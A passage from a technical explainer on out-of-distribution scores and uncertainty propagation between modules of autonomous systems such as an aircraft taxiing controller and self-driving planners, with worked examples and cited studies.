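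Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features were Gaussian, the vectors within a class would all have nearly the same length, but in the first classifier the lengths varied widely. Short vectors got low scores whatever the image showed. A plain black image causes little activity in a network and often produces a short vector, so the score could miss it. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting and scoring reduced the average miss rate to 34.9%, and the first classifier's from 58.2% to 31.3%. The division didn't help with some networks whose vector lengths were already regular. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the normalised score by using the variance of an input's distances to the different class means.

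Dividing a message by its length is unsuitable for messages in physical units because it keeps only the direction. It would make (3, 7.5) indistinguishable from (0.3, 0.75), which is an almost perfect position.

### Kernel density estimates

A single Gaussian can also misrepresent simple messages. Suppose a learned controller was trained only on runs that began about 6 m to the left or right of the line and ended before the aircraft reached it. The mean offset is zero, so an offset of zero gets the best possible Mahalanobis score, even though the controller never received that offset during training.

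A *kernel density estimate* avoids this by placing a small bump on each of the $n$ reference messages $m_i$ and adding them up:

$$\hat p(m) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{m-m_i}{h}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the bump, usually a Gaussian, and the bandwidth $h$ is its width. The OOD score is $-\log \hat p(m)$. In the example, the density is high around −6 m and 6 m and low between them. Fitting the estimate means storing the messages and choosing $h$, usually by testing which value gives held-out messages the highest density. Scoring a message takes longer as $n$ grows because the program evaluates every bump for every new message.

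The choice of bandwidth causes most failures. If $h$ is too small, even normal messages fall between the bumps and trigger alarms. If it is too large, the bumps merge and fill the gap. A suitable value between these extremes usually exists when each message is two numbers, but may not when it is a long vector. If a message has 512 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, two normal messages typically lie about 32 apart. With a bandwidth of 1, a Gaussian bump falls to $e^{-512}$ of its peak height at that distance, and a bandwidth wide enough to reach neighbouring messages blurs most of the detail in the data. A *Gaussian mixture* is a compromise that replaces the $n$ bumps with a few larger Gaussians, so it needs less computation to run.

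### Nearest-neighbour distance

The *nearest-neighbour score* is the distance from a new message to the $k$-th closest message in the reference set. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute it from features $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$ that they have scaled to length 1:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest reference vector. The score makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It also needs no training beyond the choice of $k$, which was 50 for one of their image sets and 200 for another. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a simple way to set the limit. The program computes the same distance for every reference vector, sorts the results and, to allow 1% false alarms, takes the value that 99% of them don't exceed.

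The main overhead is memory and search. A reference set of 50,000 vectors with 512 features takes about 100 MB at four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search methods can find neighbours within milliseconds even among billions of images.

The score depends on a dense reference set and a sensible scale. If normal operation includes a rare manoeuvre with fewer than $k$ examples, correct messages from that manoeuvre trigger alarms. If $k$ is very small, a few corrupted reference messages make later messages with similar corruption score as normal. A difference of 1 m counts the same as a difference of 1° in the plain distance, so engineers have to rescale physical units first, for example by dividing each number by its standard deviation.

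Published comparisons disagree about whether the nearest-neighbour score is better than the Mahalanobis distance. On a network trained on small photographs, Sun and colleagues found an average miss rate of 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis. Across 44 classifiers, Müller and Hein found average miss rates of 48.9% for nearest neighbours, 42.5% for plain Mahalanobis and 34.9% for the normalised version. Results varied widely between networks. With one network, plain Mahalanobis missed 95.5% of unfamiliar images and nearest neighbours missed 47.0%, while with another the figures were 21.0% and 50.6%. Engineers therefore need to compare the scores on messages from their own interface rather than rely on a ranking alone.

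### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks. The encoder $E$ compresses a message into fewer numbers, and the decoder $G$ tries to restore it. Engineers train both on the reference set to make the reconstruction error

$$s(m) = \lVert m - G(E(m)) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, and then use the same error as the OOD score. Each message costs one pass through both networks, regardless of the size of the reference set. The idea is that the pair learns to compress only familiar messages well.

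The invented example shows when this works and when it fails. Dividing each number by its standard deviation turns (3, 7.5) into (1.5, 1.5). The best linear autoencoder with a single hidden number stores the position along the main trend, in which the offset rises as the heading falls. It reconstructs (1.5, 1.5) as (0, 0), a squared error of 4.5, compared with an average of 0.2 for normal messages. The point (1.5, −1.5) lies on the trend and has an error of zero.

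The autoencoder perfectly reconstructs the message (7.5, −7.5), which represents an aircraft 15 m from the line with a heading of −37.5°, even though the message's squared Mahalanobis distance is 62.5. Training reduces the reconstruction error on familiar messages but doesn't ensure that the error is large elsewhere. A nonlinear autoencoder may behave differently far from the training data, but this isn't guaranteed. It can also have the opposite problem and reconstruct a correct but very detailed image badly.

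### Likelihood under a deep generative model

A deep generative model learns the distribution of its training data well enough to produce new samples. Some of these models can also compute the density of a given input, which makes $-\log p(x)$ a natural OOD score. A *normalising flow* does this with an invertible network $f$ that turns data into Gaussian noise:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

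The first term is the density of the resulting noise, and the second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Engineers fit the network by maximising the likelihood of the reference set. Scoring an input takes one pass through the network.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this score can fail badly on images. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. An alarm for low likelihood would therefore have let the house numbers through more readily than the familiar photographs. Two other types of generative model had the same problem,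 and averaging five copies of Glow didn't fix it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Their explanation starts from an approximation. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution and $q$ the unfamiliar one, with roughly equal means $x_0$ and covariances $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\}.$$

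For a simplified version of Glow, the matrix of second derivatives is negative because the log density falls on every side of its peak. If $q$ also varies less than the training data, the product is positive, and the unfamiliar images get the higher likelihood. This is the case for the house numbers, which have about the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less in all three colours. Nalisnick and colleagues also made images greyer, which reduces their variance, and the likelihood rose as predicted. The approximation is crude, and they derive the result only for the simplified model, but the result agrees with their observations on several pairs of image sets.

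The effect is much larger in high dimensions. In the two-number example, normal messages have an average squared distance of 2, and the mean scores 0. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and for a Gaussian with that many dimensions, normal samples score about 3,072 and almost none come close to 0. The mean has the highest density but looks nothing like a normal sample. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose testing whether the likelihood is typical of the training data, so that an unusually high likelihood can also trigger an alarm. This test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. As a further safeguard, *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggests comparing the deep model's results with those of a plain Gaussian.

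### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

*Feature collapse* occurs when a network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. No score computed from those features can then tell the two inputs apart, whatever formula it uses. For example, a network trained to distinguish cars from pedestrians needs only the features that separate them, so it can discard information that would show an object is neither. If it gives a horse the features of a car, every distance and density score will treat the horse as a car.

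van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrate this with a network that separates two clusters of points in a plane. Training squeezes the whole plane onto a line, and a point that began far from both clusters ends up on top of one of them. They also tested photographs against house numbers, using a method that measures uncertainty by distance in feature space. They report the AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar input scores higher than a familiar one, for which 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.498 with an ordinary network and 0.959 with one they had constrained to prevent collapse. The two networks also had different designs, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. The first network still classified 93.6% of the photographs correctly. Test accuracy can't reveal the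 problem, as *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) points out.

The constraint requires distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$K_L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; K_U\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert, \qquad K_L > 0.$$

The lower bound prevents different inputs from getting the same features. Each layer satisfies it if it has the form $h(x) = x + g(x)$ and $g$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in $x$, with $L < 1$. Then $g$ can cancel at most a fraction $L$ of the difference between two inputs, so at least $1-L$ of it remains.

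In practice the guarantee is weaker. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) reports that layers that reduce an image's resolution discard detail and can themselves cause collapse, and that most researchers get better results with a looser limit than the proof allows. The constraint also depends on a useful measure of distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data, according to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021). For example, two images of the same runway taken a metre apart can differ in more pixels than two images that differ only in whether a distant vehicle is present. An alternative is to train the network to reconstruct its input as well, but *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that some features still collapsed completely.

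Engineers can test for collapse directly by withholding a section of the data from training and then checking that the network doesn't map that section onto the features of the remaining data. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes this test and uses an aircraft's offset and heading on a runway as its main example.

An interface can cause an extreme form of collapse by design. TaxiNet reduces every image to two numbers, an offset and a heading, so even a photograph of a car park could produce ordinary values. To detect that the image is unfamiliar, a check has to use the image itself or features from earlier in the network.

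### Borrowing features from a foundation model

Another way to reduce collapse is to take the features from a network that learned from much broader data than the module itself. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested this on street scenes. They passed the training images of a driving system's perception network through large pretrained vision models and fitted several density models to the resulting features. New images then got a score without any access to the perception network. The best combination used Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, with a normalising flow. With the limit set so that 95% of normal street scenes passed, its larger version had these miss rates:

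| Unfamiliar condition | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 2% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0% |
| Real fog | 8% |
| Real night scenes | 2% |
| Real snow | 4% |
| Real rain | 35% |

Both the features and the density model contributed to these results. On real obstacles, a nearest-neighbour score on a segmentation network's own features missed 78%, and a flow on features from a similar network with narrower training missed 44%. When Keser and colleagues kept the Grounding DINO features but compared each image only with the average feature vector, the miss rate was 52%. That comparison takes almost no time once the features are available, whereas the time for a nearest-neighbour search grows with the size of the reference set. Of these methods, only the score on the segmentation network's own features avoids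 running a second network on every frame.

The flow's success is consistent with the earlier failure on photographs and house numbers, because here it models features that describe an image's content, not raw pixels. The detector caught nearly all images with artificial rain but passed a third of those with real rain as normal, so a score that does well on artificial changes may do badly on the real conditions they imitate. Unfamiliar images matter only if they cause errors, and here a segmentation network was less accurate on the images that scored as unfamiliar.

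### Choosing the reference set

Engineers designing a score for an interface have to decide which messages count as normal. They can fit the score to ground-truth values, such as true positions from a simulator, or to the upstream module's actual outputs.

Whether engineers fit the score to the true values or to the network's outputs can change the result for the same message. Suppose the covariance matrix in the example describes the true values, and the network adds independent errors with standard deviations of 1 m and 3°. The variances of its messages are then 5 and 34 instead of 4 and 25. If engineers fit the score to the true values, about 9% of the network's normal messages exceed the 99% limit. If they fit it to the network's outputs, only 1% do, but the message (3, 7.5) scores 8.9 and passes.

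The reference for scoring messages should be the downstream module's training data. If a learned controller trained on true positions, messages like (3, 7.5) are unlike its training data, and the alarms on 9% of messages indicate a mismatch between the two modules. Retraining the controller on the network's outputs would fix the mismatch, while refitting the score would only stop the alarms. If the controller trained on the network's outputs from the start, those outputs are the right reference. A handwritten controller has no training data, so the reference can only show what the upstream module normally sends.

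When engineers use real outputs, they should take them from held-out data, because a network usually makes smaller errors on the images it trained on. For example, Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, run an image classifier on validation images and fit an *isolation forest* to its outputs. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each point is alone, and points that need few splits count as outliers. The reference set should also include successful recoveries. If it contains only runs in which the aircraft stayed near the line, the check will raise an alarm whenever the controller correctly handles a large offset.

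### Scoring a message in its context

A message can be normal in one situation and strange in another. A heading of 10° is ordinary while the aircraft turns onto the runway and worrying halfway along it. Engineers can include such context $c$, for example the previous message, the speed or the location, by scoring the message and its context together. With a Gaussian model, the score separates into two parts:

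$$D^2(m, c) = D^2(c) + D^2(m \mid c).$$

The first part measures how unusual the context is, and the second measures how unusual the message is given that context. The same split explained the score of 22.5, where the offset was the context for the heading. A large first part means that the system is in a situation with little reference data, while a large second part suggests a problem with the message.

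Context also increases the number of combinations that the reference set has to cover. Valentin describes a network trained on the feature combinations (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A) but not (B, B), and asks whether (B, B) should count as out-of-distribution even if the network handles it well. A taxiing network, for example, might have seen dawn light and crossing runways, but never both together. A score on the combination would raise an alarm even if separate scores for each feature would not. Engineers can decide which behaviour is better by withholding some combinations from training and testing the module on them.

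### Lists, text and feature vectors

The scores above require a fixed number of values, but object lists vary in length. One solution is to score each object separately and use the highest score. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) similarly scores each location in an image by averaging the distances from its features to the nearest ones in a reference library, which produces a map of unfamiliar regions.

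The highest score tends to rise with the length of the list. If each of 20 normal objects has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit, about 18% of such lists will trigger a false alarm, so the limit has to depend on the length. The more serious problem is that a pedestrian missing from the list has no score. Scoring the number of objects may detect the loss of half of them, but is unlikely to detect the loss of one.

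Engineers can convert each text instruction to a feature vector with a language model and score the vector. This can detect a message in the wrong language or on an unrelated subject. But "turn left at the second junction" and "turn right at the second junction" differ by one word, and their vectors may be close together. Both are normal instructions, so even an encoder that kept them far apart would not show which one was correct.

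### Changing the upstream module

When engineers retrain an upstream module that sends feature vectors, the old reference set may become meaningless because the new network might carry the same information in a different order. Swapping the two numbers in the running example turns the ordinary message (3, −7.5) into (−7.5, 3), whose squared distance is 30. After such a change, engineers have to record new messages and refit the score.

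Engineers should retrain or retest the downstream module before they adopt a new reference set. Otherwise the detector will classify the new messages as normal even though the downstream module may never have handled anything like them. The mismatch between the modules will then remain without triggering alarms.

If the messages keep their physical meaning, the engineers can first find out what has changed by running both versions of the upstream network on the same recorded images and scoring their messages against the old reference. Suppose the new version has the constant 2 m error from the running example, which steering hides during operation. Steering can't change recorded images, so every message from the new version differs from the old version's by 2 m, and the average squared distance rises from 2 to about 4.8.

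### A plausible but wrong message

Suppose the aircraft is at (3, −7.5) but the network reports (0, 0). The true state would have scored 2.5, but the wrong message scores 0, the lowest possible score. Lowering the limit can't help, because any limit that rejected (0, 0) would reject every message. Density scores have the same problem, because no message is more common than (0, 0). A typicality test, which also rejects values that are too central, would raise false alarms whenever the aircraft was correctly on the line. Catching the error requires information that the message doesn't contain.

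A monitor can check the upstream module's input. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a check for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how much its pixel values vary) and number of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is at an extreme rarely seen in the training images. This takes little computation and could detect the dim morning light that caused problems for TaxiNet. But Dario and colleagues also describe errors on inputs well within the training distribution, which no measure of unfamiliarity can be expected to find. To catch these errors, they recommend checking the network's internal features, its uncertainty and the consistency of its outputs.

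The message history helps detect an error that appears suddenly. With the aircraft at 5 m/s and a heading of −7.5°, the offset should change by about 0.33 m in half a second. If the previous message correctly reported 3.3 m, a report of 0 m violates the half-second condition in the earlier contract by a wide margin. As with the constant error, the history can't reveal an error that was present from the start, although a long run of identical messages may be suspicious because real estimates contain noise.

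A second sensor can reveal an error no matter when it began, if the sensor is accurate enough. With the aircraft at 3 m, the satellite receiver from the earlier example could report anything from 1 m to 5 m, and only a reading above 3 m would prove that the network has exceeded its error limit. A compass accurate to 2° would reveal the error every time, because the true heading differs from the reported one by 7.5°. Without a second sensor, the network could still send a measure of its uncertainty along with the two numbers.

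## Carrying uncertainty through to the downstream decision

Two kinds of uncertainty matter at an interface. The upstream module can send an estimate of its own uncertainty with the message, such as "position 2 m, standard deviation 1 m". The downstream module can also estimate how uncertain it is about the right action for that message.

The perception network's uncertainty and the controller's uncertainty reveal different problems. If a shadow disturbs TaxiNet, the network may report an ordinary (0, 0) with a large standard deviation. A learned controller that received (0, 0) thousands of times in training will show almost no uncertainty about how to steer. If TaxiNet instead accurately reports 7 m to a controller that never trained beyond 2 m, the uncertainty should appear in the controller. A handwritten steering rule produces no uncertainty estimate of its own, so it depends entirely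 on the one it receives.

### What a best guess leaves out

Many modules send only their best guess to the next module. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued that every module in a self-driving car should send its uncertainty and accept uncertain inputs. Robotics researchers had long built modules with probabilistic outputs, but few had studied probabilistic inputs.

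In the main example, which is hypothetical, an oncoming car is about to turn across the path of a self-driving car. The perception module detects the car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the module sends only its best guess, the prediction module gets no sign of a turn. If it sends probabilities for the lane and the indicator, the prediction module can calculate the chance that the car will cross, and the planner can slow the self-driving car.

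Passing on only a best guess is especially harmful when one mistake is far worse than the other. Suppose a detector gives a 40% probability that a shape is a pedestrian but outputs only objects above 50%. The planner then receives no sign of a possible pedestrian. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, and braking would prevent the collision, the planner should brake for any probability above 0.1%. McAllister and colleagues suggest a map of possible object locations that weights each object by its probability of existing.

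Sending full distributions takes more computation. An upstream module can send a set of samples, but the downstream module then has to process each one, which may be too slow for a moving vehicle. McAllister and colleagues left open the choice of an efficient format.

The two modules also have to agree on what the uncertainty means. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal can change its form and purpose at an interface, and that its user may make different assumptions about its calibration. For example, a network might send "1 m" as a standard deviation while the controller treats it as a bound on 95% of errors. If the errors are Gaussian, 32% of them exceed 1 m, over six times as many as the controller allows for.

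### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. Suppose five versions of TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position as 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 m in clear light. In dim light, they give 0.5, 1.0, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.5 m. The average is 2.0 m both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.14 m to 1.11 m.

If each of $K$ networks outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, the ensemble's total variance is

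$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first term estimates *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, such as an overexposed image. The second measures the disagreement between the networks and estimates *epistemic* uncertainty, which more training data could reduce. It is therefore the more useful term for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

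A single network's output can't separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. If two classifiers both give a 50% probability that an image shows a pedestrian, both predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is also 50%, but the predictions conflict. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain that treating one network as the only possible model sets the epistemic part to zero, so any uncertainty due to missing knowledge counts as noise.

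Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's neurons at each training step. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, engineers leave it on during operation, run the same input several times and measure how much the answers vary. The repeated runs approximate sampling from a distribution over possible networks.

The downstream module can use either method. For example, an ensemble of five controllers would receive the same message and produce five steering angles, whose spread estimates the controller's own uncertainty.

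*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys tests of these methods. In one set of driving simulations, a measure of epistemic uncertainty showed promise for predicting imminent crashes. Ensembles also performed well in several comparisons. However, McAllister and colleagues cautioned that in long pipelines, uncertainties from separately built ensembles don't necessarily combine into a meaningful total.

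### Conformal prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* turns a module's past errors into a set of possible values. Engineers run the finished network on $n$ calibration images with known positions and sort the absolute errors. To cover the true position with probability $1-\alpha$, they take the error $q$ at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and send the interval

$$[\hat p - q,\; \hat p + q].$$

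With 999 calibration images and a target of 95%, $q$ is the 950th smallest error. The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from one distribution. It holds even if the errors aren't Gaussian or the network is inaccurate.

Engineers can adapt the interval's width to each image by dividing each calibration error by the ensemble's standard deviation $\sigma$ for the same image, finding $q$ from these ratios, and sending $\hat p \pm q\sigma$. The interval then widens when the networks disagree.

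| Method | Preparation | Work for each message |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of $K$ networks | Train and store $K$ networks | $K$ passes, which can run in parallel |
| Monte Carlo dropout with $T$ samples | Train one network with dropout | $T$ passes through the same network |
| Fixed conformal interval | Train one network and label a calibration set | One pass and one addition and subtraction |

Coverage is an average over all conditions. Suppose 90% of images come from midday, when the interval contains the true position 99% of the time, and 10% come from early morning, when it does so 59% of the time. Overall coverage is 95%, but the controller receives an interval that misses the true position for 41% of morning images.

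### Why calibration can fail under shift

An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 90% of the messages that a module labels 90% reliable should be correct. Engineers can only test calibration on the data they have, and a good result may not hold under other conditions.

Suppose the network's position errors are Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. A 95% interval then extends 1.96 m to each side of the estimate. If the constant 2 m error from the running example is added to these errors, the interval contains the true position only 48% of the time. Its width stays the same, so the controller cannot use it to detect the change.

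An adaptive interval would help only if the ensemble's spread increased, which may not happen. If the camera is knocked out of alignment, the estimates from all five versions of TaxiNet could shift by 2 m while their standard deviation stays at 0.14 m. Sinha and colleagues note that classifiers often give high probabilities to wrong answers on OOD inputs, and that it is generally difficult to keep any confidence measure calibrated under distribution shift.

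Calibration also doesn't make an estimate informative. Lin and colleagues give the example of a predictor that always reports its average accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated, but it can't show which predictions are likely to be wrong.

### From message error to steering error

If the upstream module sends a covariance matrix with its message, the downstream module can estimate how much the errors affect its output. Let $m$ be the true state and $m+\varepsilon$ the message, where the error $\varepsilon$ has a mean of zero and covariance $\Sigma$. This $\Sigma$ describes errors, unlike the matrix in the Mahalanobis distance, which describes how the messages themselves vary. Let $g$ be the downstream module and $\eta$ its own error, with covariance $Q$. For small errors,

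$$g(m+\varepsilon) + \eta \;\approx\; g(m) + J\varepsilon + \eta,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ with respect to the message. The output error is therefore about $J\varepsilon+\eta$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are uncorrelated, the products of the two average out to zero, and the output covariance is

$$J\,\Sigma\,J^{\mathsf T} + Q.$$

Suppose a taxiing controller steers by 0.5° for each metre of offset and 0.2° for each degree of heading error, both towards the line. The network's errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1 m and 2°. Then

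$$J\,\Sigma\,J^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5 & -0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\ -0.2\end{pmatrix} = 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41,$$

so the steering angle has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.41}\approx 0.64°$. The position error contributes 61% of the variance even though its standard deviation is the smaller number, because the controller responds more strongly to a metre than to a degree.

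The handwritten rule adds no variance of its own. If a learned controller with the same gains and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3° replaced it, the variance would rise by 0.09, to 0.50, and the standard deviation to 0.71°. In a longer chain, each module applies the same propagation formula to the covariance it receives. This takes only a few matrix multiplications, and standard machine learning software can compute $J$ for a neural network.

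The formula describes random errors around zero, so it omits the constant 2 m error. That error changes every steering command by 1° without adding any variance. Engineers have to measure such a bias separately and correct for it.

### When the linear rule fails

The derivation uses one slope for all plausible messages. This is exact for the handwritten rule but can be badly wrong for a controller that switches between actions. Suppose a controller steers 3° left if the estimated position is positive and 3° right if it is negative. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the switch, so the formula gives a variance of zero. If the aircraft is 0.1 m to the positive side and the position error has a standard deviation of 1 m, the controller steers the wrong way 46% of the time, and the true standard deviation of the steering angle is about 3°.

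Running many sampled messages through the downstream module avoids this problem. The resulting commands may form two peaks, as they do here, and their average would then be misleading. For example, a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right should not take the average of the two paths, because it could hit the obstacle.

The steering variance also depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the errors in position and heading, and becomes $0.41+0.4\rho$. A correlation of 0.8 raises the standard deviation to 0.85°, and a correlation of −0.8 lowers it to 0.30°, because the errors then partly cancel. Independence is a poor default assumption when both estimates come from the same image, since one shadow can affect both.

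Errors can also persist over time. If ten successive position estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, the error of their average, after correcting for the aircraft's movement, has a standard deviation of 0.32 m. If the same shadow causes the same 1 m error in all ten estimates, the average is still wrong by 1 m. A filter that assumes independent errors will report less uncertainty with each estimate, even though the error has not shrunk.

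### A test in simulated traffic

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists three ways autonomous-driving researchers have carried perception uncertainty into prediction: passing the perception network's features on directly, bypassing error-prone steps such as tracking, and giving the predictor probabilities as inputs.

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested the last of these with two models that predict other road users' paths. Trajectron++ receives each road user's position and motion. HAICU has the same basic design but also receives the probability that the road user belongs to each class, such as car or pedestrian. Uber's software in the Tempe crash passed on only one class at a time, which hid how uncertain the classification was.

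The same planner used both predictors. For each predicted position of another vehicle, it draws an ellipse

$$(y-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu) \le \beta$$

that should contain the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. It enlarges this region to allow for the size of both vehicles and keeps the car out of it. For a probability of 95%, $\beta$ is 5.99, so a standard deviation of 1 m in every direction gives a circle with a radius of 2.45 m. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the radius. Underestimated uncertainty therefore lets the car drive too close to others, and overestimated uncertainty blocks space it could have used.

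With 8-second predictions, the planner's overall driving score was 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++, where higher is better. The average time to collision was 2.52 seconds with HAICU and 1.19 seconds with Trajectron++. With 3-second predictions, the driving scores were closer, at 0.72 and 0.64, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.04.

Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to better uncertainty estimates, but the scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The nuPlan simulator supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU did not receive any during the driving tests. Any benefit must have come from training or from other differences between HAICU and Trajectron++. HAICU gave higher probabilities to what happened, but its calibration error in nuPlan was no better than Trajectron++'s. A baseline that assumed constant speed and direction scored 0.72 with 8-second predictions,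 well above Trajectron++, even though its fixed uncertainty estimates were by far the worst of the three.

In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues changed the uncertainty directly by scaling HAICU's covariances. Multiplying them by 5 lowered the driving score from 0.73 to 0.64. Multiplying them by one third raised it to 0.77, a gain within the standard error of about 0.04. Multiplying them by one quarter helped the car make more progress but reduced the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. The best setting depends on how much progress the engineers will give up for a longer time to collision.

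### Chains of language-model calls

When one language-model call uses the output of another, engineers sometimes estimate the reliability of the whole chain by multiplying the confidence of each step. This is correct only if the steps fail independently. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2),$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if step $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a success probability of 1/2 and so does the chain. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the chain never succeeds. The product is 1/4 in both cases, even though the confidence for each step is perfectly calibrated.

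Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that they fail independently, and the error from this assumption grows with the length of the chain. For ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the product is about 60%. But if every failure comes from a misunderstanding of the request that spoils all ten steps at once, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. Multiplying also assumes that any failed step ruins the result, which isn't true of a system that can notice an error and retry.

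Newer methods try to track how uncertainty passes from one step to the next. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes one of them, UProp, which separates the current step's uncertainty from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. These correspond to the downstream module's own uncertainty and the uncertainty it receives. Another method, SAUP, weights each step's uncertainty by its context. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20% over methods that use only the final step. However, both methods need repeated samples, the model's internal probabilities or labelled runs, which are often unavailable when a developer uses a commercial model over the internet.

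A simpler option is to ask the model for its confidence and include it in the text that the next step receives. Lin and colleagues tested stated confidence with four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

### Uncertainty that changes the decision

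The same uncertainty can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Suppose the position error has a standard deviation of 1 m and the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line. If the network reports 0 m, the chance that the aircraft is already outside the limit is practically zero. If it reports 7 m to one side, the chance is about 16%. The steering uncertainty is 0.64° in both cases, so even propagating the uncertainty correctly to the controller's output doesn't show how serious the error is.

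Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should assess the whole system's competence, not only a single module's. In their drone example, failing to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species is unlikely to cause a collision, but failing to detect a nearby tree may well cause one. Yet the image of the bird could get the higher OOD score. They consider measuring how unreliable a module is on its current input a useful first step, but engineers also have to work out how that unreliability affects the decision. The effect depends on the state of the system, because the same missed detection may matter at high speed but not at low speed.

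*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving by checking whether resolving an uncertainty would change the plan. If a distant object could be a bin or a parked motorcycle and the car would take the same path either way, the planner doesn't need to distinguish them. But the plan may depend on whether the object is a bin or a child.

### Comparing predicted costs with observed costs

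*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a runtime detector that raises an alarm only when a wrong prediction makes the car's situation worse than the planner expected. If another car was predicted to stay in its lane but turns into the self-driving car's lane, the detector should raise an alarm. If it turns away instead, the detector should not raise one, even though the prediction was just as wrong.

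The detector uses the planner's *cost function*, which gives a higher number to a worse situation. In the main experiment, this was a weighted sum of seven terms, including the time to collision, the distance to other road users and the comfort of the ride. The detector works in four steps:

1. The predictor produces $M$ samples of where another road user may go.
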